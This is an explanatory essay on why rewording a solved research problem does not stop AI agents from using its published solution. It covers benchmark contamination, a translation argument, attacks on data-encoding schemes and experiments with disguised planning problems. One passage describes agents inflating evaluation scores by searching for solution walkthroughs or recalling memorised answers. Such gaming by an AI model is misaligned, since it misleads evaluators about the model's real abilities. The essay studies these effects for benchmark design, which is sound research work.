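# Why disguising a known research problem does not remove its published solution

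## What is a disguised research problem, and why do test builders make one?

A disguised research problem is an already solved research problem in new wording. Test builders give it to an AI system, hoping that the system will not recognize its source and will have to solve it afresh. Most of the systems tested are agents, which are language models that run in a loop with tools, so they can write code, run it, look at the result and try again. AI developers want to know how well agents can do machine learning research, because an agent that improves the training of AI models could speed up AI development. *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) connects tests of this ability with the safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

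The practice stands or falls with the builder's hope. A solver who sees through the new wording can still reach for the old solution.

### The parts of a benchmark

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring them. A task for machine learning agents usually has a description, some data, a scoring program and a reference result. Chan and colleagues at OpenAI based their tasks on 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the best predictive model for a given dataset. Each task's description comes from the competition's web pages. The data include examples with known answers, from which a model can learn, and a test set whose answers are hidden from the agent. Chan and colleagues wrote the scoring programs themselves, which compare the agent's predictions with the hidden answers using the scoring rule in the competition's description. The reference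 result is the competition's leaderboard, which is used to rank the agent's score among those of the human entrants.

In one of the 75, for example, a group of chemists and mathematicians called CHAMPS asked entrants in 2019 to predict the "scalar coupling constant" of pairs of atoms, which is the strength of the magnetic interaction between them. Quantum mechanics gives the constant accurately enough, but the calculation can take days or weeks for one molecule. Entrants received the three-dimensional positions of the atoms in each molecule and a long list of pairs with known constants. The score was the logarithm of the average error for each type of coupling, averaged over the types, so cutting the error by one per cent changed the score by the same amount for every type.

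A benchmark is meant to measure a particular ability, called its construct. *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, by Truong, Wang and colleagues, separates a benchmark's design, which specifies the construct, from its content (questions, answer keys and scoring rule). A public solution does not damage the content, so the scoring program still computes the correct number, but a high number may now reflect something other than the construct.

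### How a public solution spoils a task

One way the solution can reach the agent is through its training data. Language models learn from text on the public web, where Kaggle winners often post their approach. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that models may have trained on all of Kaggle's public material, including the solutions and the data that the researchers used to make their test sets. In early experiments, they gave an untuned version of GPT-4 the first few rows of Kaggle's well-known Titanic passenger dataset, and the model could recite several more from memory.

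An agent with internet access can also look up the solution during the test. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, a post from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, Hamin and Edelman call it "solution contamination" when a model accesses information that improperly reveals the solution, for example by searching the web for walkthroughs of a hacking challenge. A test builder can prevent such searches by cutting the network connection, but this doesn't remove what the model learned in training. According to the survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), contamination is a bigger problem for benchmarks that ask an agent to reproduce or rediscover published findings than for other benchmarks, because the papers are very likely in the training data. That is an inference from how developers collect training text, though it is hard to doubt for well-known papers.

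METR's *Desiderata*, the research organisation's list of requirements for people who build agent tasks, includes a criterion meant to exclude such cases. Ideally, nobody has posted the solution or is likely to, and it is "not especially close to anything in the training corpus", the text from which the model learned. A current model's failure to recall the solution is not enough, since a later model may have memorised it in more detail. The examples in the list replace the problem outright. Because Python is open-source, a task to write a Python interpreter (a program that runs Python code) becomes a task to write one for a newly invented, esoteric language.

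METR's *Bounty*, a post that METR marked as out of date in March 2024, offered money for new tasks. In the comments, a writer of data puzzles offered some published ones and said that, if a model had memorised the solutions, one could change the names and the settings that generate the data. The writer asked how similar a new puzzle could be to an old one, and METR answered with the rule of thumb that a human should not find the task much easier with the help of solutions to similar things online. A builder who changed only the names would have trouble meeting this rule, because it concerns how useful the old solution is, whatever the wording of the task.

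Another reader, bruce g, doubted that anyone could satisfy the criterion for long. If METR published a paper on how models performed on a task, the reader argued, somebody would post a solution, even if only the task's author had ever thought about the problem before. METR replied that it would probably not make the full details of every task public and might share them privately with researchers. This secrecy helps, but Truong and colleagues point out that every test of a commercial model sends the task to the company that runs the model, which may store it, and that outsiders have less reason to trust a score on questions they cannot inspect. So the objection seems to hold for any benchmark whose builders publish its tasks, and eventually for many of the others.

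### Why builders reuse solved problems

The obvious remedy is to keep writing new problems, but this is expensive. METR ran a bounty, since paused, for tasks that would take a professional at least six hours, and some more than twenty. It offered a base price of three times the cost of having a person do the task, so a task that took an engineer ten hours at $100 an hour would earn $3,000. A bonus could raise this to $4,500, but a task with a public solution would probably not qualify for it. Someone other than the author also had to work through the whole task to look for ambiguities and shortcuts, and METR expected this checking to be a substantial part of the labour.

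Those were tasks whose authors could say what a good result looks like. With real research questions the scoring becomes the harder part. Abram (2026), in *Toward Evaluation Frameworks for Multi-Agent Scientific AI Systems*, describes the bind: on a solved problem, a system with internet access will mostly show how well it retrieves and summarises, while on an unsolved one the tester may have no way to check the answer. (Abram's own way out is to generate problems by program that are hard to solve and easy to verify, which is possible in some fields and not in others.)

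Testing agents on unsolved problems takes a lot of work, as *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) shows. Lee and colleagues recruited ten scientists, most with current or former posts at US national laboratories, and obtained 15 open problems. For each problem, a scientist proposed an unpublished follow-up to one of their own papers and stated the conditions a good follow-up would have to meet. An AI agent turned these statements into task descriptions and grading checklists, and the scientists made 112 edits to them. Nine agents then took more than 1,900 hours to produce 135 papers, and an automated judge took another 63 hours to grade them. Six of the problems required a machine with eight high-end graphics processors. Lee and colleagues then made the code and data public, so these problems too are now exposed in the way METR's reader described.

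Even with a published result, scoring can take a lot of work. In *PaperBench* (2025), a benchmark in which agents try to replicate machine learning papers, a single grading checklist and its notes took "many tens of hours of labor" to produce, and one of the paper's original authors had to verify each checklist.

Reusing a finished competition avoids nearly all of this expense. The data are ready, a program does the scoring, and the leaderboard shows both that the problem is solvable and how well people did on it. METR told contributors that they could draw on existing sources, including Kaggle, though ideally ones without public solutions. But a finished competition is no longer unfamiliar, and a builder who disguises it tries to make it unfamiliar again with some editing.

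### Four depths of disguise

The source problem is the solved problem a builder starts from. A disguise is a rewrite meant to stop the solver from recognising the source problem, and some rewrites go deeper than others. Suppose a builder rewrites the scalar-coupling competition four times, each time building on the previous version.

| What the builder changes | The competition afterwards |
| --- | --- |
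| Names and provenance | The task is still to predict scalar coupling constants for pairs of atoms, but the text no longer mentions Kaggle, CHAMPS, the prizes or the dates. |
| Technical terms | Molecules become "clusters", atoms become "particles", and the coupling constant becomes the "link value" of two particles. |
| Subject | The clusters become steel frames and the particles become joints. The link value is now the strength with which a vibration at one joint reaches another. |
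| Encoding of the data | A table of distances between joints replaces the files of coordinates, and code numbers replace the chemical symbols. |

The shallowest change is to reword the problem description. Chan and colleagues did this by hand for all 75 of their descriptions to see whether scores depended on familiar wording. Abram suggests both removing a paper's identifying details and rewriting its notation, to stop a system that knows the paper's result from faking the steps that lead to it.

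Each depth of disguise leaves clues for the next one to remove. With the names gone, a chemist can still recognize the problem from the phrase "scalar coupling constant". After the builder replaces that phrase, the data files still contain the letters C and H. Even the steel frames would look odd to an attentive solver, because many of their joints would be about 1.09 units apart, the length of a carbon-hydrogen bond in ångströms. A thorough builder would have to rescale the distances as well.

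A deeper disguise also hurts the honest solver. Someone who believes the problem is about steel frames will apply what they know about steel, which will mislead them because the numbers come from molecules. METR asks that tasks not be weird or confusing in ways that unfairly throw the agent off, and a change of subject can easily break that rule.

### Answer, method and identity

A builder who speaks of "hiding the solution" could mean hiding the final answer, the method, or the identity of the problem. In the scalar-coupling task, the final answer is a list of numbers, one for each pair of atoms in the test set. A method is a way of getting such numbers, for instance a neural network that treats each molecule as a graph, with atoms as points and bonds as lines, and passes information along the lines. The identity of the problem is that it is the CHAMPS competition of 2019 or, more loosely,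 that it is about molecules.

Chan and colleagues used separate defences to protect the answers, prevent copied methods and hide each competition's identity. They cut new test sets for most of the competitions and required that a trained model produce the predictions, so that the agent could not write down labels it remembered. They also compared the agent's code with 50 leading public notebooks from the same competition and disqualified any attempt with a similarity score above 60 per cent, though they admit that it is difficult to detect a reused high-level strategy this way. The rewritten descriptions were the only defence meant to hide which competition the agent was working on.

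Rewording a task hides only which problem it is. A competition's description normally contains neither the answers nor the winning method, so rewriting it cannot remove them. The builder can only hope to stop the solver from connecting the task to the answers or method, whether they are on the web or in the model's own memory.

Here, "published solution" means a publicly available method for the source problem, and "answer" means the result for one particular instance. The distinction matters because a method can still work when memorised answers don't. A fresh test set, for example, makes a memorised list of answers useless, but the method works as well as before. Similarly, no existing program will run code in METR's invented programming language, but textbooks have explained for decades how to write an interpreter.

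Whether a published solution works on a task depends on the task's structure, meaning the relations among the inputs, the allowed actions and the score that the solution relies on. Different solutions rely on different structure. The graph network needs input that specifies which atoms are neighbours, or from which this can be worked out. Averaging the predictions of several models, another common trick, needs much less structure and would carry over to almost any competition of this kind.

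A solver recognizes a disguised problem when they identify the source problem, or at least its type. Recognition comes in degrees. One solver may name the competition and its year, while another notices only that the steel frames behave like molecules, which may be enough for them to think of the right method.

Contamination occurs when a score is raised by prior or covert access to answers rather than by the ability the test claims to measure. Chan and colleagues cite a definition based on the effect, which is artificially inflated benchmark performance that does not generalise to new tasks. Under either definition, contamination differs from recognition. A chemist who has never heard of Kaggle could recognise the molecules disguised as steel frames and still have no access to the answers, and a model could continue a memorised table of data without identifying the competition it came from.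 In the disputed case, which lies between these two, a solver recognises the problem and then applies a method it learned from the published solution.

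## Why does the published solution still work behind the disguise?

A solver who recognises the molecules behind the steel frames can turn the joints back into atoms, run a method from the 2019 competition on them, and rewrite the predicted coupling constants as link values. It can be proved in two lines that the same procedure works in any field, provided the solver can undo the disguise and the disguise leaves the scoring unchanged.

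### The translation argument

Let x be an instance of the source problem, s a candidate solution, and v(x, s) the score of s on x. In the scalar-coupling competition, x is the set of data files, s is a list of predicted constants, and v measures how far the predictions are from the hidden constants.

A disguise consists of two translations. One of them, f, turns the instance x into the disguised instance y = f(x), which here means the files about steel frames. The other, g, turns a candidate t for the disguised task back into a candidate for the source problem, so a list of link values becomes a list of coupling constants. Builders may never write g down, but they rely on it whenever they reuse the old scoring program or the old leaderboard, because both deal in coupling constants. If v′ is the score in the disguised task, the disguise preserves the structure when

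v′(f(x), t) = v(x, g(t)) for every x and every t.

In other words, a candidate earns the same score in the disguised task as its translation earns in the original.

Now let A be a published method and A(x) the candidate it produces for x. A solver who has y and knows both translations can compute

t = g⁻¹(A(f⁻¹(y))).

They translate the instance back, run the method, and translate the result forward. This t scores exactly what A scored on the source problem:

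1. v′(y, t) = v(x, g(t)), by the condition above, since y = f(x).
2. g(t) = A(x), by the choice of t, so v′(y, t) = v(x, A(x)).

The proof doesn't require the disguise to be fully reversible. If two source instances have the same disguise, the condition holds for both, and the solver can work from either. Some source candidates can also lack a counterpart in the disguised task, as long as A(x) has one. But if the disguised task accepts only whole numbers as link values and the method produces decimals, no t translates into A(x), and the solver has to round.

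A disguise can change the candidates' scores without changing their order, in which case the best published method keeps its rank. Suppose the builder multiplies every link value by ten. The competition's score is the logarithm of the average error, so every candidate's score shifts by the logarithm of ten and the ranking stays the same.

Many disguises also change the scores slightly, for instance because the builder rounds the rescaled distances. Suppose a higher score is better and the two sides of the condition never differ by more than ε. Then t scores within ε of what A scored. If A came within δ of the best possible score on x, then t comes within δ + 2ε of the best possible score on y, because the disguise can lower t's score by up to ε and raise the best competing score by up to ε. For example, if the best possible accuracy on the source problem is 92 per cent, A reaches 90, and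 the disguise shifts accuracies by at most one point, then the translated solution reaches at least 89 per cent and no solution to the disguised problem can exceed 93.

This bound assumes that the solver recovers x exactly. If x is slightly wrong, how much worse the result gets depends on the method. A neural network that predicts coupling constants will probably tolerate small errors in the distances, while a method for breaking a code may fail on one wrong digit.

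### How this compares with a reduction

This argument closely resembles a reduction in complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are for computers. A reduction translates instances of one problem into instances of another, so that anyone who can solve the second can also solve the first. For example, a school that must schedule exams without clashes can draw a point for each exam and a line between any two exams that share a student. If a program can colour the points so that no line joins two of the same colour, the school can use the colours as time slots, even if the program's author never thought about exams.

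The builder's f and g form a reduction from the source problem to the disguised task. Anyone with a source instance could disguise it, solve the disguised version, and translate the solution back. So the disguised task is at least as hard as the source problem, apart from the work of translating. The solver needs a reduction in the opposite direction, from the disguised task to the source problem, which f⁻¹ and g⁻¹ provide.

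Complexity theorists usually require a reduction to be quick to compute, but they don't require it to be quick to reverse. An f that is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse would therefore satisfy the condition on scores and still prevent a solver from translating back. Encryption is such an f, and a builder who wants a stronger disguise might well use it.

The textbook reduction also applies to yes-or-no problems and has to work for every possible instance. A machine learning benchmark scores solutions by degrees, so the argument here needs a condition on scores. The benchmark also has only a handful of instances, so a solver can use a translation that works only for this dataset.

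### When no translation is needed

In machine learning, a solver can often apply A directly to the disguised data, without computing f⁻¹ or even knowing that f exists. A method works because the data meet certain premises. If A scores at least c on any data that meet its premises, and the disguised data meet them, then A scores at least c on the disguised data.

Least squares, the standard way to fit a linear formula, makes the same predictions after an invertible blending disguises its input columns. Let X be a table with one row per example and one column per measurement. Least squares finds the weights b for which the predictions Xb have the smallest total squared error. Suppose the builder replaces X with XM, where M is an invertible matrix, so that each new column is a blend of the old ones and means nothing by itself. Fitting the blended table gives the weights M⁻¹b, and the predictions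 are (XM)(M⁻¹b) = Xb, the same as before. The fit undoes the blending even though neither the solver nor the program was given M.

Other methods rely on different structure in the data, so a disguise that preserves what one published solution needs can break what another needs. A decision tree predicts by checking conditions such as whether column 3 exceeds 7. If the builder stretches a column, the tree gives the same answers because the values stay in the same order, but blending the columns can ruin its predictions. A nearest-neighbour method copies the answer of the most similar known example. It is unaffected if the builder rotates the whole cloud of data points, but it can go wrong if the builder stretches a single column.

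A winning competition entry usually combines several kinds of methods. Averaging several models works almost anywhere, but a formula from physics may require distances in ångströms, so to use it the solver must know what the disguised quantities stand for, or at least their correct scale. The less a method depends on the subject, the less the solver has to recognise about the original problem, and recognising its type may be enough.

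### Misprinted stamps

A classic problem in statistics and machine learning concerns labels that are wrong at known rates. For example, a medical test might flag 80 per cent of people who have a disease and 40 per cent of those who don't. The problem is to work out how many people are ill from the share the test flags.

Here is the same problem in disguise. A depot handles parcels of type 1 and type 0, and a faulty machine stamps each parcel with a type. It stamps "1" on a type-1 parcel with probability 0.8 and on a type-0 parcel with probability 0.4. In a large batch, 52 per cent of the parcels are stamped "1". What share of the whole batch is really type 1?

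Call the true share p. Parcels stamped "1" come from both types, so

0.52 = 0.8p + 0.4(1 − p) = 0.4 + 0.4p.

Solving for p gives the standard correction:

p = (0.52 − 0.4) / (0.8 − 0.4) = 0.3.

Only 30 per cent of the parcels are type 1, although 52 per cent carry the stamp. The formula subtracts and divides three numbers, so the same numbers would give 0.3 for patients, photographs or steel joints.

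The standard error carries over too. With 10,000 parcels, the observed share of 52 per cent has a standard error of about 0.5 percentage points. Dividing by 0.4 gives a standard error of about 1.25 points for the corrected share, the same as for 10,000 patients.

The correction also works inside a larger machine learning task. Suppose the depot wants to predict a parcel's type from its weight and has only the stamps to use as training labels. An ordinary model can estimate q, the probability that a parcel of a given weight carries a "1". If the misprint rates don't depend on weight, the probability that the parcel is type 1 is (q − 0.4)/0.4, which exceeds 0.5 exactly when q exceeds 0.6. So the solver trains on the faulty stamps as if they were correct and then raises the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.6.

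The correction for the share of type-1 parcels assumes that the solver knows the two misprint rates, that the rates hold for this batch, and that they differ from each other (otherwise the formula divides by zero). Predicting from weight also assumes that the rates don't vary with weight. A builder can replace every noun in the problem without changing any of these assumptions.

### What the argument leaves open

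The proof assumes that f is known, but in practice the solver has to find it. Whether language models find it is an empirical question.

Finding f can also take a lot of computation. If five code numbers stand for five chemical elements, there are only 120 ways to match them up, and a program can try them all. If the builder has shuffled twenty columns, there are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible orders, which is too many to try. A solver with access to the original table would instead compare the columns' averages and ranges and might match most of them in minutes. This is harder if the builder has also rescaled each column, and an agent with a time limit may do better to treat the task as new.

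The argument applies to methods. A final answer carries over only if the builder disguises an instance that somebody has already solved, in which case a remembered answer s translates into g⁻¹(s) and gets the same score. With fresh data, only the method carries over. For example, if 60 per cent of the parcels had carried a "1", the correction would give (0.6 − 0.4)/0.4 = 0.5, and a solver who remembered "0.3" from a textbook would be wrong.

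### Encodings that a learner can still use

New names and shuffled columns are weak disguises by the standards of cryptography. *Cryptography*, a textbook chapter, opens with a 1982 maxim from Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali: "A good disguise should not reveal the person's height". Under perfect secrecy, someone who intercepts a message learns nothing new about its content. A builder could try to meet this standard by encrypting the data so that it reveals nothing about the molecules.

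A benchmark task has to contain enough information for someone to solve it, so its encoding cannot be perfectly secret. This suggests that the published solution may be able to use any structure the encoding leaves for honest solvers, and that removing this structure would block them both.

The closest thing to a theory of this dilemma comes from research on privacy. For example, a hospital that wants outsiders to train a model on its X-rays without seeing them might publish an encoded version. In *Is Private Learning Possible with Instance Encoding?*, Carlini, Deng and colleagues (2020) asked whether an encoding can be both useful for training and private. The hospital could easily achieve usefulness alone by publishing the images unchanged, or privacy alone by replacing every image with the same blank.

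Carlini and colleagues measured privacy with a guessing game. An attacker picks two examples with the same label, the defender encodes one of them, and the attacker must guess which. An encoding is private in this sense if no attacker does noticeably better than chance.

Their most general theorem concerns an encoder that learns about the labelling rule only through the dataset. It assumes two different labelling rules, each of which labels half of all examples "1", and a learner that trains on the encoded data and then labels original data slightly better than chance. Then, for some labelling rule, there are two datasets differing in only one example whose encoded forms an attacker can tell apart. The theorem guarantees an advantage of only about 1/(3n) over guessing for a dataset of n examples, so with 1,000 examples the attacker would be right about 50.03 per cent of the time.

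The attacker does far better under stronger assumptions. Suppose the encoder treats each example separately, a trained model can predict labels from the encodings with low enough error, and the same encodings could be used to learn many unrelated labelling rules. The attacker can then train one classifier for each rule. One might reveal whether the hidden photograph shows an animal, and another whether it shows an outdoor scene. With enough of these facts, the attacker can identify the photograph.

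When a single labelling rule splits the examples evenly and a learner does better than chance on the encodings of both classes, the theorem leaves two possibilities. Either an attacker can tell apart encodings from the same class, or someone can efficiently extract an almost perfect classifier from the scheme. Carlini and colleagues illustrate the second possibility with an encoder that replaces each example with its correct label. Nobody can then recover the example, and the learner is always right, but only because the encoder has already done the learning, so a benchmark disguised this way would give away its answers.

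These theorems apply to disguised research problems only by analogy. They are about hiding individual examples, whereas the builder wants to hide which public problem the examples came from. A learnable encoding that hid the source problem would not contradict them. Carlini and colleagues also note that their results do not rule out encodings that prevent an attacker from reconstructing the examples, even if the attacker can tell them apart. The attacks work because a learner and an attacker can draw on the same regularities, and that reason seems to carry over to disguised problems.

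### Two encodings that failed

Attackers used those regularities to break InstaHide, a prize-winning scheme for encoding images. Its strongest version blends two private images with four public ones, using random weights, and then randomly flips the sign of each pixel value. Its creators published a challenge of 5,000 encoded images made from 100 private ones, and Carlini and colleagues recovered nearly identical copies of all 100.

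The attack began by taking the absolute value of every pixel, which cancels the random signs. It then used a neural network trained to detect whether two encodings shared a private image, which was 91 per cent accurate on images outside its training set. Comparing all pairs in the challenge took ten minutes and sorted the encodings into groups, one for each private image. A second network, which compared an encoding with four members of a group, raised the accuracy to 96 per cent. The last step was to solve for the pixel values that best explained all the blends at once.

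This last step required the blending weights, and the attackers could read most of them from the published labels. InstaHide blends the labels in the same proportions as the images, because training a model requires information about how much of each class an encoding contains. The scheme could hardly have left out this information without hurting honest users.

InstaHide draws new random weights and signs for each encoding, whereas NeuraCrypt, a later scheme, encodes a whole dataset with one secret key, a case the theorems of 2020 didn't cover. NeuraCrypt cuts each image into patches, passes them through a neural network with secret random weights, and shuffles the results. The network also mixes in a code for each patch's position. *NeuraCrypt is not private* (Carlini, Garg and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack on a public challenge to match original images to their encodings, with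 both supplied. The attack matched every one correctly in under six hours on one machine. It started from a network that could tell, somewhat better than chance, whether a patch and an encoded patch belonged together. Matching whole images this way was right about 2 per cent of the time, and the researchers improved this in stages to 50 and then 100 per cent.

In a statement that the paper reprints, NeuraCrypt's creators replied that the attack did not address the intended use. They argued that a hospital would publish only the encodings, and that an attacker who already had the original X-rays would have no reason to attack. They had also set a second challenge without matching originals, which remained unsolved. Carlini and colleagues thought this challenge less meaningful, but acknowledged that their attack needs some known originals.

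NeuraCrypt's creators considered it unrealistic for an attacker to have the original data, which is a reasonable view for hospitals. But when a builder encodes a public competition, the originals are on the web. A solver who suspects the source can download the data, or may remember parts of it, and has a good reason to match it with the encodings, since the match would lead to the published solution. The solver would, however, have to guess which dataset to compare with and what kind of encoder was used, both of which NeuraCrypt's attackers knew.

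The NeuraCrypt paper also describes an ideal encoding, which swaps each image for a random other image with the same label. Carlini and colleagues agree that it hides the originals perfectly, but they prove that anyone who can run such an encoder can extract the labelling rule from it with just two labelled examples, one from each class. Encoding the two examples repeatedly under fresh keys yields unlimited training data, since the encodings of all images in a class look alike. To classify a new image, one encodes it many times and takes a majority vote. The encoder must therefore already contain the knowledge that the learner is supposed to acquire, so a benchmark that used it would again give away the answers.

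More recent work has made the trade-off more precise without removing it. In *Formal Privacy Proof of Data Encoding*, Xiao, Suh and Devadas (2024) prove that no non-trivial encoding that preserves the properties needed for effective learning can offer cryptographic security in the worst case. They also show that adding noise to simple encodings, such as blending or shuffling, gives a weaker but calculable guarantee. A builder could use this method to conceal the problem to some extent, but every solver would then have noisier data.

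### Hiding an instance from the machine that solves it

In the privacy research, the attacker and the learner could be different people. A disguised task is harder to protect because the builder wants to hide something from the system that has to solve it. Abadi, Feigenbaum and Kilian studied a situation of this kind in *On Hiding Information from an Oracle*. Player A wants to know the value of a function for some input x but lacks the computing power to calculate it. Player B has the power and will evaluate the function on anything A sends. A wants to send a disguised input y and use B's answer to work out the value for x, without letting B infer x.

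For some functions this works perfectly. One example uses the powers of 2, keeping only the remainder after division by 11. A wants to know which power leaves a remainder of 9. She picks a random secret number, say 7, and calculates that the seventh power of 2 leaves a remainder of 7. She multiplies that remainder by 9 to get 63, which leaves a remainder of 8, and sends B the 8. B replies that the third power gives 8. A subtracts her secret 7 from 3 and adds 10, because the remainders repeat every ten powers, and gets 6. This is correct, since 2⁶ is 64, which leaves a remainder of 9. Because her secret number was random, B was equally likely to receive any of the ten possible remainders, whatever A's question was. With numbers hundreds of digits long, A could not have found the answer alone.

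B learns nothing about A's input x, but knows exactly what kind of problem it is and can use the best published method for it. A then translates the result back, as g does in the argument above. So a published solution can work perfectly even when the instance is perfectly hidden. A benchmark builder needs to hide the method's relevance, which hiding x does not do.

For many other functions, even the instance cannot be hidden, given a standard assumption. *Encrypted Queries to Multiple Oracles (Extended Abstract)* (1990) summarises a result by Abadi and colleagues on NP-hard functions, which are at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. A player limited to fast computation cannot evaluate such a function by querying a single oracle B while hiding everything about the instance x except its size, unless the "polynomial hierarchy" collapses. This hierarchy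 is an infinite ladder of classes of ever harder problems, and most theorists believe its levels are distinct. The abstract also reports positive results for a player who can spread her queries over several oracles.

The original proof requires perfect hiding, and Mu and Vasudevan point out in *Instance-Hiding Interactive Proofs* that it fails if B can learn even a negligible amount about x. They prove a similar limit that allows for such small leaks, in a setting where B must also convince A that the answer is right. A still can't hide instances of NP-hard problems, again unless the hierarchy collapses. She can hide instances of some problems with enough internal symmetry for her to turn her instance into a random one, as she did with the powers of 2.

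The negative results don't prove that disguising a benchmark must fail. They apply when B must learn essentially nothing, whereas a benchmark builder only needs the solver not to think of Kaggle. They also concern the hardest instances of a function, while a benchmark uses particular datasets.

### Testing the dilemma

The builder could try to hide a program instead of the data, since some agent tasks include code, such as a simulator that the agent may run. In *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs*, Barak, Goldreich and colleagues (2012) proved that no general method can scramble every program so that its text reveals no more than its inputs and outputs do. They did this by constructing programs whose source code one can rebuild from any version that computes the same function. But they call the construction "somewhat contrived" and leave open whether weaker kinds of scrambling,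 or scrambling for useful special classes of programs, could work. The builder might therefore be able to hide a particular simulator.

Even a perfect disguise would not defeat every published solution. Many search methods only feed a program inputs and compare the outputs, so they would work on the scrambled simulator as well as on the readable one. The disguise would most hurt people who hoped to understand the simulator by reading it, and that understanding is a large part of what a research test is supposed to reward.

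A recent benchmark proposal faces the same tension. In *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant*, Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues (2026) suggest publishing test questions as the intermediate numbers that a language model computes and stores when it reads a text. A model could answer the questions from these numbers, but developers could not easily train on them. Al-Lawati and colleagues acknowledge that attackers can reconstruct the text from the numbers for some model designs, though less easily for many newer ones. They also think rewording the questions offers little protection, since models often train on the reworded formats too.

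Encoding benchmark questions could well keep them out of future training data. But Al-Lawati and colleagues require that a model give about the same output for the encoded question as for the plain one. So a model that recognises a Kaggle competition in plain text and answers accordingly should do much the same with the encoded version. They also list MLE-bench, the Kaggle-based benchmark of Chan and colleagues, among the benchmarks that fit their proposal badly or only in part, because whether an agent's work is correct depends on the path it takes and not on a single answer.

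Disguising the data with homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on data that stay encrypted, would favour a solver who already knew the published solution, as long as the task description let them work out which method to use. They could run that method on the encrypted data and return an encrypted result. A solver who didn't know the method would want to plot the data, check where a first model goes wrong and revise it, but the encryption would hide both the plots and the model's errors.

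The simple form of this dilemma is too strong, though, because honest solvers and the published solution may depend on different structure, and an encoding can keep the first kind and remove the second. NeuraCrypt's encoded patches, for example, no longer contain pixels, so a winning entry built on a network trained on ordinary photographs would no longer get the kind of input it relied on. But NeuraCrypt's creators found that new models could still learn from the encodings. A builder who used such a scheme could therefore block one particular published solution and leave the task solvable.

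Doing so requires the builder to know which structure the published solutions depend on, and a competition may have dozens of solutions, some of which assume very little. It also prevents honest solvers from using such networks or learning anything by looking at the pictures. The old leaderboard was a main reason for reusing a solved problem, but it ranks people who worked with intact images, so it no longer shows what a good score on the encoded task would be.

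## Do language models see through a disguise?

Researchers measure how often language models can undo a disguise by presenting the same problem in different ways and comparing the scores. Older models usually lose most of their score when the familiar words are removed. Reasoning models, which write out their working at length before answering, often name the source problem and keep much more of their score. But a lower score does not by itself show that the disguise hid the source problem, because a model can recognise a problem and still fail to solve it.

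### Blocksworld in other words

Blocksworld is a toy problem from research on automated planning. Blocks stand in towers on a table, a hand can hold one block at a time, and the solver must find a sequence of actions that produces a required arrangement. If block B stands on block C and the goal is to have C on B, the shortest plan has four actions: lift B off C, put B on the table, pick up C, and put C on B.

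Mystery Blocksworld is Blocksworld with the same rules but different words. "Block B is on top of block C" becomes "object b craves object c", and an empty hand becomes "harmony". Lifting one block off another is called "feast", putting a block on the table is "succumb", picking one up from the table is "attack", and stacking it is "overcome". The plan above becomes "feast b from c, succumb b, attack c, overcome c from b". The prompt includes what must be true before each action and what changes afterwards, so a solver has enough information to find the plan without ever thinking of blocks.

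Both versions belong to PlanBench, a planning benchmark from 2022. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) tested a series of models on 600 instances with three to five blocks, first in plain words and then in disguise. The paper also tested Fast Downward, a conventional planning program that doesn't use the meanings of the words. It solved all 600 instances in both versions, in about a quarter of a second each.

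With one worked example in the prompt, GPT-4 solved 206 of the plain instances (34.3 per cent) and 26 of the disguised ones (4.3 per cent). Without the example, it solved 210 plain instances and 1 disguised one. Llama 3.1 405B did best of the ordinary language models on the plain instances, solving 62.6 per cent, but it solved fewer than 1 per cent of the disguised ones under the same conditions.

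Those results are now mainly of historical interest. In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of its reasoning model o1, which solved 97.8 per cent of the plain instances and 52.8 per cent of the disguised ones. Mystery Blocksworld had by then been public for about two years, and Valmeekam and colleagues wondered whether the disguise had entered the training data, so they made another version in which every name is a random string such as "b6e9q4r60gagvdcn". o1-preview still solved 37.3 per cent of these instances, on which they report that earlier models scored "flat zeroes". They also changed the prompt format for this version, so the random strings may not explain the whole difference between 52.8 and 37.3 per cent.

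Rewording a problem can affect a model's results for reasons unrelated to planning. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave no answers to the disguised problems because its safety filter rated the exchange as possibly dangerous, presumably due to words like "attack" and "pain".

### Renaming by degrees

Mystery Blocksworld replaces all the words at once, but Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) varied the proportion in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*. They took 40 Blocksworld instances and replaced none, a quarter, half, three quarters or all of the names of actions and facts with meaningless tokens. They tested Qwen 2.5-72B, an open model from 2024. A program carried out each plan step by step and accepted it only if every action was allowed and the plan reached the goal.

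| Share of names replaced | Valid plans |
| --- | --- |
| None | 67.5% |
| 25% | 62.5% |
| 50% | 47.5% |
| 75% | 37.5% |
| All | 40.0% |

The model produced 27 valid plans with the original names and 16 with complete renaming. With so few instances, the 95 per cent confidence intervals are wide, at 52.0 to 79.9 per cent for the original names and 26.3 to 55.4 per cent for complete renaming. The overall decline is probably real, since the instances are the same at every level, but the small rise at the end is not meaningful.

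The model never declined to answer. Its extra failures were plans with malformed actions or actions that the rules didn't allow at that point. The checking program also rejected any action name missing from the renamed vocabulary, so a model that recognized the original problem and planned in terms of blocks would still fail if it wrote "stack" instead of the meaningless token the task required.

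Qwen 2.5 kept more than half of its score under complete renaming, whereas GPT-4 had kept about an eighth. The two tests differed, so this doesn't show that Qwen 2.5 is the better planner. Debnath and colleagues gave Qwen 2.5 problems with shorter plans (at most ten actions, compared with sixteen in the GPT-4 test), wrote them in a formal planning language, and told the model to reason through the changes of state. How much a disguise lowers a score evidently depends on such details as well as on the disguise.

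### Textbook problems in costume

Meaningless words are an unusual kind of disguise, and a benchmark builder would more likely use a plausible story. Duchnowski, Pavlick and Koller (2025), in *A Knapsack by Any Other Name*, tested this with a dataset called EHOP, for "Everyday Hard Optimization Problems". It starts from three famous problems:

- In graph colouring, the problem behind the exam timetable, the solver colours a network of points with as few colours as possible.
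- In the knapsack problem, the solver picks the most valuable set of items that stays within a weight limit.
- In the travelling salesman problem, the solver looks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities.

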